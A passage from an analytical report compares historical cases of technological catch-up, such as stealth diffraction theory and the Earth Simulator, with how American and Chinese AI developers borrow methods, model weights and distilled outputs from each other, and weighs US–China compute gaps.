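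The standard method, physical optics, treats each patch of metal facing the radar as part of an endless flat sheet. The radar wave makes electric currents flow in the metal, and those currents send out the reflected wave. This works well for large smooth surfaces but ignores the extra currents near sharp edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, found a practical way to include them. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, calculated the reflection in four steps:

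1. Use physical optics to find the reflection from the surfaces.
2. Assume that the current close to an edge is nearly the same as on an endless metal wedge with the same angle. Physicists had known the exact solution for a wedge since 1896.
3. Subtract the physical-optics part from the wedge solution, which leaves only what the edge adds.
4. Add up this extra contribution along all the edges, and add the total to the reflection from the surfaces.

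Edges matter more as an aircraft becomes stealthier. A designer can tilt the surfaces to reflect radar waves away from the radar, but the edges still send some back. Ufimtsev (2014), in *50 Лет Физической Теории Дифракции (ФТД)*, a lecture on the theory's fiftieth anniversary, compares physical optics and his own theory with measurements on a cone-shaped model of a missile's nose. His theory agreed fairly well with the experiment, but physical optics gave values up to 1,000 times too small. An error that large means a radar would detect the object from more than five times as far away as its designer expected.

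The Air Force translated the book in 1971. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret development group, the Skunk Works, later credited it with the idea behind stealth, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. He probably overstated its role, because the book deals with simple shapes of ideally conducting metal, such as strips, disks, cylinders and cones, and contains no aircraft design or method for making one fly.

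American engineers had to supply the rest, and much of it already existed. The Air Force had paid for research on radar reflection since the 1950s, especially at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and had built a range in New Mexico to measure reflections from models. Northrop had set up its own radar physics group in the early 1960s. Mitzner (1974) describes Northrop's work on calculating radar cross-sections under an Air Force contract that began in December 1970, before the translation came out. Lockheed and Northrop also had computer programs that added up the reflections from hundreds of simple shapes. Stealthy shapes tend to be unstable in flight, so the aircraft needed computers to make constant small corrections faster than a pilot could.

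Stealth aircraft were also hard to manufacture, because workers had to make panels to unprecedented tolerances and apply radar-absorbing materials whose properties changed with temperature and humidity. At both companies, designers and production staff worked in the same building so that they could solve such problems directly. Lockheed flew a prototype 20 months after receiving the contract for it, and the first production aircraft, the F-117, 31 months after receiving the contract for that. The Air Force put the F-117 into service in 1983, nine years after the programme began and 12 years after the translation.

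The contest between Northrop and Lockheed suggests that the theory did not decide which company won. Westwick writes that Northrop's team in particular recognised the theory as a breakthrough, but Northrop lost the first competition. Northrop's design was a compromise between radar experts and engineers who cared more about how the aircraft flew, while Lockheed had put its radar experts in charge. Northrop later won the contract for the B-2 bomber, whose long range made good aerodynamics more important.

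American engineers might also have managed without Ufimtsev. The American mathematician Joseph Keller had developed another theory of edge reflections at about the same time. Keller's theory gives infinite values in some places, such as the boundary of an object's shadow, where Ufimtsev's still works. Engineers with only Keller's theory could have repaired it or relied more on measurements, but they would probably have taken longer. Access to the Soviet book seems to have helped, perhaps a lot, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary.

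The Soviet Union, Ufimtsev's own country, benefited less from the theory. The Soviet institute used it to calculate radar reflections from ballistic missiles, but Ufimtsev said that senior designers were "absolutely uninterested". The Soviet Union faced weaker air defences than the United States did, so it had less need for stealth, and its computers were years behind, which would have made the calculations for an aircraft much slower. Soviet analysts had learned of the American stealth programme from the American trade press by 1975 and could read the theory in the original Russian, so lack of information was not the obstacle.

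American readers may have had access to the central idea for years before they used it. In 1956 the American Institute of Physics announced that it would translate a Soviet journal, and Ufimtsev first published the idea there in 1957. If the English edition included his article, Americans could have read it more than a decade before the stealth programme. By 1974 the Air Force had developed an urgent need for the idea and gained computers that could apply it to a whole aircraft.

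### A faster computer with a different design

In 2002 the Japanese company NEC installed the Earth Simulator, a computer for climate and earthquake research, in Yokohama. It performed 35.86 trillion calculations per second on a standard test, about five times as many as the best American machine. It led five successive editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2004).

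The Earth Simulator was a vector computer, which applies the same operation to a whole row of numbers at once. American companies had pioneered such machines, Control Data in the 1960s and Cray in the 1970s. But Tech Monitor reported that by November 2004 only 21 of the 500 fastest computers were vector machines. Most American makers had moved to machines that divide the work among many ordinary processors.

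The United States had also made it hard for its own scientists to buy Japanese vector computers. In 1996 an American climate research centre chose an NEC machine over one from Cray. Cray complained that NEC was selling below cost, and in 1997 the government imposed duties of 454% on NEC's vector supercomputers and 173% on Fujitsu's. The duties ended in 2001, when Cray agreed to sell NEC's machines in the United States. Mainly because of this policy, American users had little experience with the leading Japanese designs for several years.

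IBM took the opposite approach to NEC. Its Blue Gene/L used a huge number of slow processors that needed little power and little space. Figures from TOP500 (2005), from when the machine was about half its final size, show the difference:

| | Earth Simulator | Blue Gene/L |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 5,120 | 65,536 |
| Measured speed (trillion calculations per second) | 35.86 | 136.80 |
| Theoretical maximum | 40.96 | 183.50 |
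| Power | 3,200 kW | 716 kW |
| Speed per processor (billion per second) | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| Speed per kilowatt (billion per second) | 11 | 191 |

Each of NEC's processors was more than three times as fast as one of IBM's, but IBM got 17 times as many calculations from each kilowatt. IBM could therefore keep adding processors long after a machine like NEC's would have become too expensive to power and cool, and did not need to learn how to build a better vector processor.

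IBM's Blue Gene/L first beat NEC's Earth Simulator in September 2004, with 36.01 trillion calculations per second against 35.86 trillion, in a test at IBM's own laboratory, according to eWeek. By November it had reached 70.72 trillion. A NASA computer built by another American company, SGI, came second with 51.87 trillion, according to TOP500's *November 2004* (2004). SGI used more than 10,000 Intel processors, so two American companies had overtaken NEC with different designs. Both machines were built for government contracts, according to Network Computing's *U.S. Wins In Supercomputer Wars* (2004).

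This is the strongest case of a country regaining a lead with its own design. But the two and a half years it took to regain first place understate the time IBM needed. IBM had announced the Blue Gene project in 1999, before the Earth Simulator existed, and had first designed it to model how proteins fold, according to eWeek's *Supercomputing List Wears Blue Genes*. The United States could respond quickly because a suitable project was already under way.

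The lead was also narrower than a lead in a whole industry, since a single Japanese machine had passed the American ones in 2002 while the United States still had excellent chip designers and computer makers. The ranking depends on one test, which solves a large set of linear equations. Even on that test, the Earth Simulator reached 88% of its theoretical maximum, against 75% for Blue Gene/L. It may have kept an advantage on some climate programs, which have to move a lot of data between calculations. First place has since changed hands several times among the United States, Japan and China.

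### Comparing the cases

| Case | Foreign access | Domestic effort | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | A British engine, drawings and engineers | Experience with turbosuperchargers | 1 to a first flight, longer to a good fighter |
| Rockets | No Soviet designs, but German engineers since 1945 | New agencies and very large budgets | 0.3 to a satellite, nearly 12 to the Moon |
| Computer chips | Visits to Japanese plants, machines and agreements | Processor design and factory reform | About 8 |
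| Stealth aircraft | A published Soviet theory | Two decades of radar research, computers and skilled production | 9 from programme to service |
| Supercomputers | Very little, and little needed | Low-power design and government contracts | 2.5, or 5 from the start of the project |

The years in the table measure the time taken to reach different milestones. A first flight is much easier to achieve than a large share of the world market, and the initial gaps differed too. The figures of one year for jets and eight for chips therefore can't be used to compare the value of British and Japanese help.

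There are also only five cases, and all ended in success, so we can't use them to estimate how often a follower succeeds without access. A fair sample would include technologies in which the United States fell behind and stayed behind, such as DRAM memory chips. None of the cases involved complete isolation either, because American engineers always knew that the leader's machine worked.

The effects of money and foreign access are hard to separate because governments tend to seek both when they are alarmed. Britain's engine arrived during a war in which the United States was spending heavily on aircraft, and the outcry over Sputnik brought money for both rockets and translations. General Electric and Westinghouse offer the closest to a fair comparison because they worked in the same country at the same time and only one had Whittle's engine. But they also differed in experience and chose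 different types of engine, so the eleven months between them only roughly measure how much the British engine helped.

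## What AI developers take from foreign papers, model files and outputs

American AI developers already borrow from Chinese ones, although the United States leads. They use methods from Chinese papers, run and adapt Chinese model files, and in at least one case have trained a model partly on a Chinese model's answers. This borrowing is a much closer comparison for a country that is behind in AI than the cases of rockets or memory chips. Some developers have also described in detail what they took and what they still had to work out themselves.

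### GRPO: learning from a group of answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. PPO, a method that OpenAI published in 2017, needs a second network to predict how well an attempt will score. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this network is difficult to train because an attempt usually gets a score only at its end.

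DeepSeek found a way to do without the second network. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in a paper on mathematics, and the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it for a large general model. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward, R.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group: A = (R − group mean)/(group standard deviation).
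4. The program makes the words in answers with a positive A more likely and the words in the others less likely, with a limit on most changes.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory, compared with three for PPO.

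Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company trained its first reasoning model with GRPO, a method from DeepSeek's papers. The model wrote up to 128 answers to each problem, and Microsoft trained it only on problems it solved between 10% and 80% of the time. Microsoft also took the wording of an early prompt from DeepSeek's papers, along with a technique for ignoring very unlikely words during training and a reward similar to DeepSeek's for not mixing languages.

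The published formula was not stable enough for Microsoft's long training runs, so its engineers made two changes. One automatically adjusts the limit in step 4 to keep the model's answers varied enough for it to keep discovering things. The other caps how strongly a single word can affect an update where the original formula sets no cap. Microsoft calls both changes simple but crucial. DeepSeek's papers gave Microsoft a good starting point, and it learned the rest from its own failed runs.

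### Muon: an American idea that Moonshot scaled up

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW, the most common one, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in the United States in 2024, treats the proposed changes to a layer as a single matrix, M. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the change in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets all those strengths to 1, so that a few strong directions cannot dominate the update.

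Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot made two additions to Muon in 2025 so that it would work for large models, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). They added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step to stop them from growing too large. They also corrected for the shape of each matrix. The typical entry of UVᵀ is 1/√max(m, n) for a matrix with m rows and n columns, which is 1/32 for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and 1/64 for a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix. Without a correction, the parameters of the larger matrix would change half as fast. Moonshot multiplied each update by √max(m, n), which makes the typical change the same in every matrix.

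Moonshot trained a model with 16 billion parameters this way. *Dion* (2025) examined whether the method would work for a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, and estimated that Muon's calculations for one kind of matrix would take about 24 seconds per training step. Llama 3 took about a million steps, so this would have added roughly nine months to its training. By late 2026 Microsoft had used Muon for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), so developers had evidently found faster ways to do the calculations.

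Xin also shows that a developer who reads about an improvement in a paper still has much work to do. The study tested a newer proposal to weaken Muon's weight decay towards the end of training. The proposal seemed to save about a third of the compute when training with and without this change used the same settings, but the saving was about 3% after Xin tuned each version separately. The best settings also changed with the size of the model. Using settings predicted from two small models on a larger one lost a good part of the improvement.

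Xin did all of this on a single modest chip, but the largest model had only 15 million active parameters (those a model uses for any given word), less than a two-thousandth of the number in MAI-Thinking-1. A follower therefore needs little computing power to check whether a published idea works at all, but far more to find the right settings for a frontier model.

### Multi-head latent attention and its American substitute

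While a language model processes a text, every layer stores pairs of number lists, called keys and values, for each earlier token (a word or part of a word). In a long conversation, these lists can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short compressed list for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. If a layer has 128 attention heads, the parts that use information from earlier text, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, the layer stores 32,768 numbers per token. A compressed list of 576 numbers would take up about 1/57 as much memory.

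The idea is one of DeepSeek's best known, but neither Microsoft nor the American company Thinking Machines used it in their 2026 models. In both companies' models, groups of heads share keys and values, and five out of six layers look back only a short distance. Microsoft AI credits this pattern of layers to Google's Gemma 3. In Microsoft's model, 80 heads share eight sets of keys and values, and the short-range layers store them for only the last 512 tokens. For a very long text, the model stores about 340 numbers per token in the average layer, fewer than in the compressed example above. American developers therefore had a usable alternative to a prominent Chinese method, though this doesn't show that the two designs work equally well.

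*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, makes a stronger claim about Chinese influence, that Chinese laboratories developed advances that are now industry standards. Its main examples are step-by-step reasoning and mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Luong credits DeepSeek with making these popular, not with inventing them. GRPO and the changes to Muon are Chinese contributions, but both improve on American methods. American developers could probably have made such improvements themselves eventually, so these cases suggest only that Chinese papers have been helpful.

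### Rebuilding a result without the paper

A leading developer may publish only that it has succeeded. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses two cases in which followers also succeeded with little more information than that.

AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came from Google DeepMind in London. When it won a prediction contest in December 2020, outsiders learned its broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Within about seven months, a small group of academics led from Seattle built a similar but less accurate program called RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of how closely the predicted shapes match the real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The academics published on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published its methods.

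OpenAI announced o1, the first of the current reasoning models, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only two weeks to reproduce the basic result. The gap between releases is an imperfect measure of how long imitation takes, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and its rivals may already have been working on the same idea.

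These cases are strong evidence that followers don't strictly need access to a leader's models and research to reproduce an advance. Once followers know that something works, they know where to direct their money and people, and a leader can hardly hide that it works while selling the product. But both groups of followers were still behind when they finished. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold2, and OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 appeared. A follower that takes four to seven months to reproduce each advance would stay about as far behind as Chinese developers are now.

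### Chinese models in American papers and patents

The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED magazine reviewed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. WIRED found Alibaba's Qwen models in more than 60 papers by American authors and Meta's Llama in more than 100 from Chinese institutions. Those counts may include papers that used the foreign model only for comparison. About 3% of all the papers reviewed were collaborations between the two countries.

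*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of papers, as well as patents and software. It reports that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. Researchers at American companies use models from both countries, with a slight preference for American ones. But inventors often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude in US patents and almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek.

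Jin and colleagues think that companies use Chinese models more than they disclose in their patents, and that they omit them out of legal and political caution. That is plausible, given how freely the same companies' researchers write about these models. Publication delays could also explain part of the gap. Patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, and Chinese models became popular in the United States mostly after R1's release in January 2025, so many of the relevant applications may not be public yet.

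### Chinese model files in American products

A developer that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a training run that may have cost many millions of dollars. The developer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

Many American companies, including Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, sell access to such models. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026), which also names the three companies above. Microsoft has offered R1 to its cloud customers, though the US government has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Some model files come with conditions.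 For example, Moonshot requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it if they offer Kimi K3.

Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to a report by ATOM that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital cites in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. In January 2026 The Deep View put downloads of the Qwen family at more than 700 million. Sequoia adds that most American AI startups seem to use Chinese models somewhere in their products, but it gives no survey to support this.

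None of these figures measures how much American developers depend on Chinese files. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and a student's weekend experiment counts as one adaptation, as does a company's main product. The totals cover the whole world and leave out the leading American models, which can't be downloaded. A 69% share of open-model adaptations is compatible with a much smaller share of all the AI that Americans use.

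Jin and colleagues found that the best fine-tuned versions of open models, made by people other than the original developers, repeatedly equalled or beat the official releases in every size class. The advantage was greatest for small models and shrank as models got larger. Part of it may come from choosing the best of many attempts, since a few will score higher on a given test by luck or because their makers trained them for it. Fine-tuning therefore looks like a good way to make a better small or specialised model, but a much less promising way to pass the leader's largest one.

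Chinese developers also make heavy use of each other's releases. The newsletter AI Proem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, relays conversations from a trip to Beijing in early 2026. People there claimed that Moonshot and Z.ai had built recent models on DeepSeek's designs and then closed the remaining gap with better late-stage training. They also said that an American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a dataset labelled by experts and have exclusive use of it for a month or two, after which Chinese developers could buy part of it for $1 million or $2 million. If this is right, a lag of several months partly reflects the time spent waiting for inputs and then running the training. The newsletter presents these stories as unverified and notes that the same companies' technical reports describe large training efforts of their own.

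### What distillation transfers

A developer that is behind can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which provide worked examples of reasoning that its model would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. DeepSeek did this with its own model in 2025, when it used about 800,000 of R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. At around 5,000 tokens each, the answers came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in a large model's main training.

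Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
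| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation transfers common skills to small models much better than difficult ones. The smallest model distilled from R1 scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH, but only 36% as high on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it scores only nine points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. None of the distilled models matches R1 on any of the three tests.

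The amount of computing power this saves is uncertain. For the distilled models, Epoch AI finds a saving of several times on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH, so the estimate depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3, an open model that used distillation among other techniques, beat similar models after training on a sixth as much text. OpenAI probably distilled its "mini" models from larger ones, and users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concludes that the evidence "weakly" suggests a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills. That is a fair reading, but these examples measure different things (training text in one case and model size in another), so the saving for a frontier model could be much larger or smaller.

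### Inkling

The clearest American case is Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, using the Muon optimizer for its large matrices and an expert design that largely follows DeepSeek-V3. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned Inkling on answers from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company says this step took a small fraction of the compute, and that most of the later training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at problems.

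Inkling therefore drew on Chinese papers and Chinese outputs, and the company's own results show how far it got:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 58.6% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 71.3% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 29.4% | 35.9% | 53.3% |
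| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.1% | 92.6% |

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 on 18 tests, not counting safety tests. Inkling beat K2.5, whose answers it had learned from, on 15 of them. It beat K2.6, which Moonshot had released in the meantime, on only seven. It beat Claude Fable 5, the best American model in the comparison, on one.

A student model can clearly outperform its teacher. Nobody outside Thinking Machines can tell how much the Kimi data contributed, because the company has not published results for a version trained without it. The data could have mattered a lot despite its small share of compute, since a short period of training on good examples can save much later trial and error. Inkling was the company's first large model, and a more experienced developer might have gained less from the data or used it better.

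Microsoft AI kept other models' answers out of its training data and started reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on any examples of step-by-step reasoning. The resulting model was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, on many tests. Microsoft argues that distillation produces abilities faster but leaves them less robust and harder to steer. It has a commercial reason to say this, because it sells models to businesses that worry about the origins of training data. Still, its model shows that a well-funded American developer can get close to the frontier without training on the outputs of other developers' models.

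### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have relied on distilling American models much more than this. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was 10,000 tokens long, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

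Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told the agency that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view fits the public evidence better. GRPO and multi-head latent attention did not come from Claude's answers. Epoch AI notes that developers who want a model to reason well in many settings usually need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning. It also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could copy the results. Sequoia Capital has reason to stress the value of distillation, because it campaigns for American startups to get a legal way of distilling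 American models. But it too says that distillation does not explain the whole Chinese lead in open models, and thinks it closes the expensive last part of the gap. Nobody outside these companies knows how large that part is. Some analysts have looked for one model's characteristic phrases in another's writing, but this has also led to suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this method.

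The legal position of an American company trying to catch up would depend on how the leading developer released its models. Thinking Machines could use Kimi's answers openly because Moonshot had published the model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers this way, and a leading Chinese developer could adopt the same rule or keep its best model to itself.

### Can a follower pass the leader this way?

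Epoch AI argues that a developer with less computing power has a chance of overtaking the leader only through new methods and better data of its own, because reproducing the leader's methods and distilling its models mainly help with catching up. The catch-up model implies the same, because the follower has less left to borrow as it gets closer to the leader.

Training time also limits what a developer can gain by copying. Even if a follower understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version. The leader would spend those months on its next model and, at the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, would gain another three or four points. A developer that only copied would therefore always be behind the leader, as the Soviet copiers of IBM's computers were.

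Inkling beat Kimi K2.5, and one of AI Proem's readers asked why Moonshot's and Z.ai's models outscore DeepSeek's if those companies simply wait for DeepSeek's releases. Both cases fit the argument, because the follower added a great deal of its own training to what it had borrowed, and the published model it passed was behind the frontier. A capable follower can pass a released model fairly soon because that model no longer changes, while the leader keeps improving its own.

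Epoch AI also accepts that catching up makes it easier to overtake later, and reinforcement learning is one reason why. Microsoft AI first collected 16 answers to each problem and dropped the problem if none was right. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so the model hardly ever learns from such problems. If distillation raises its success rate to one in five, the chance is 97%. The model can then improve through its own trial and error, and the method doesn't limit it to the teacher's level. A follower that starts with distillation can thus begin making its own discoveries sooner. Microsoft's model reached that stage without distillation, which suggests that distillation saves time and computing power but is not indispensable.

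It is less certain whether the leader or a follower will find the new methods. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most computing power. It doubts that borrowing could make up for a ten-fold shortage of computing power. DeepSeek has shown that a follower short of chips can also invent important methods, perhaps because the shortage forces it to. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American developers with more chips adopted them. If an American follower published as freely, the leader could use its discoveries too.

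Easy borrowing can also discourage invention. One person told AI Proem that people in their organisation believed months of experiments could produce less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. Waiting may well be sensible for a company that only needs a good model to sell, but if every company in a country waited, nobody there would practise the work needed to take the lead. American companies similarly bought Russian rocket engines for two decades without learning to build them. If China then stopped releasing its best models, Sequoia Capital says, American companies' products would keep working but slowly fall behind.

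## What American computing power and automated research could replace

Most followers in AI so far have had less computing power than the developers they were chasing. DeepSeek was short of chips when it followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. An American follower would probably have more chips, more money and better-paid researchers than the Chinese leader. This is the strongest reason to think the United States could regain a lost lead without Chinese help.

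### How large the compute gap is

Compute is the computing power available for experiments, training and running models. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. More recent estimates put the American advantage lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a ratio of nine to one, and Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gives about seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, uses a starting ratio of about six to one.

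| When | What the source compares | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Chips owned by five American cloud companies and by all Chinese companies | about 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | AI compute of the two countries | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| November 2026 | Compute capacity of the two countries | 7 to 1 | Hoover Institution |
| December 2026 | Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms | 6 to 1 | Rhodium Group |

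Smuggled and rented chips explain much of this spread. Epoch AI's data on owners leave out smuggled chips, but its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that such chips, equal in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, reached China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Adding those chips raises China's share from about 5% to 7.5% and lowers the ratio from 14 to about 9.5. Rhodium's ratio is lower still because it also counts chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A new American rule restricted such rentals in November.

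The true number of smuggled chips could be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China. If those chips delivered as much computing per gigawatt as OpenAI's, they would come to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. But even China's total is small by American standards. If 660,000 is a third of China's total, the total is about 2 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million in 2025.

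China is also adding chips far more slowly. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations found that the company's AI chips would provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites a similar estimate of 1% to 2% of American production in 2026. In Rhodium's forecasts for 2030, the United States has between three and 17 times as much compute as China. The low figure assumes that Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips and that China's own production goes well, and the high figure assumes that Washington enforces strict controls and China's production goes badly.

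American companies can also spend much more than Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of US GDP. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend just over $53 billion in three years, according to Brookings. But American companies cannot turn their money into computing power immediately. CNAS (2026) found that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, and new chip factories take years to complete. Carnegie adds that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing American data centres.

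American developers trying to catch up could get compute faster by redirecting chips that are already running. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Moving all of that to research would roughly double its research compute, but it would have to shut down its products.

### Effective compute

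More chips do not guarantee a better model, because some developers get more out of each chip than others. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A developer that needs half as many chips for the same result has twice the efficiency.

Suppose that effective compute alone determines how good a model is, and that the United States has ten times China's physical compute. The United States then falls behind only if Chinese methods are more than ten times as efficient. If they are fifteen times as efficient, American effective compute is 10/15, or two thirds, of China's. To catch up, American developers have to become 1.5 times as efficient as they were, which narrows the efficiency gap from fifteen-fold to ten-fold. They could therefore catch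 up while still knowing much less than the leader.

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a ten-fold compute advantage with one to two years of progress. By that rule, a 1.5-fold compute deficit means a lag of two to four months. A country with no more chips than China would face the whole fifteen-fold gap, a lag of 14 to 28 months. The frontier has sped up since the essay appeared, so these lags would probably be shorter today, but the extra chips would still remove most of the delay.

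The American follower must also allow for the roughly three months a new training run takes. If the leader's effective compute grows ten-fold every 18 months, it grows by almost half in that time. The follower therefore needs 2.2 times its original effective compute instead of 1.5 times. It could reach that level by narrowing the efficiency gap to about seven-fold, or by moving more chips into the run.

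Epoch AI doubts that a developer could overcome a ten-fold shortage of compute, partly because a method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged. The developer with fewer chips needs methods that help it far more than they help its rivals. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the developer with more chips can also test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

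If China took the lead, its developers would also lose some of the help they get now. Distillation saves compute when the rival's model is stronger, and the American models would then be weaker. The Astral Codex Ten essay found no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2 were more efficient than American ones. Epoch AI's author admits relying on limited evidence, however, and does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

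### One good developer may be enough

A more serious objection is that national totals are the wrong measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs to concentrate enough compute at one developer to match American models. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make it in large numbers or try out many new ones.

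Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The margin for error is then much smaller, as this table of American effective compute relative to Chinese shows:

| Chinese efficiency advantage | With 10 times the chips | With 3.5 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 5-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 15-fold | 0.67 | 0.23 |

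With 3.5 times the chips, the American developer falls behind once the Chinese one is more than 3.5 times as efficient, and a few good inventions might be enough for that. The lead goes to whoever has the best single model, so the ratio of 3.5 between developers is a better guide than the national ratio of ten to how easily the United States could lose it. The national total matters more for regaining the lead, because the country could move chips to its best developer, though its companies are rivals and would be reluctant to pool them. If current trends continue, CSIS expects a single frontier training run to need millions of chips by 2030. At that scale, China's national total would again limit its best developer.

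### What the United States would still have

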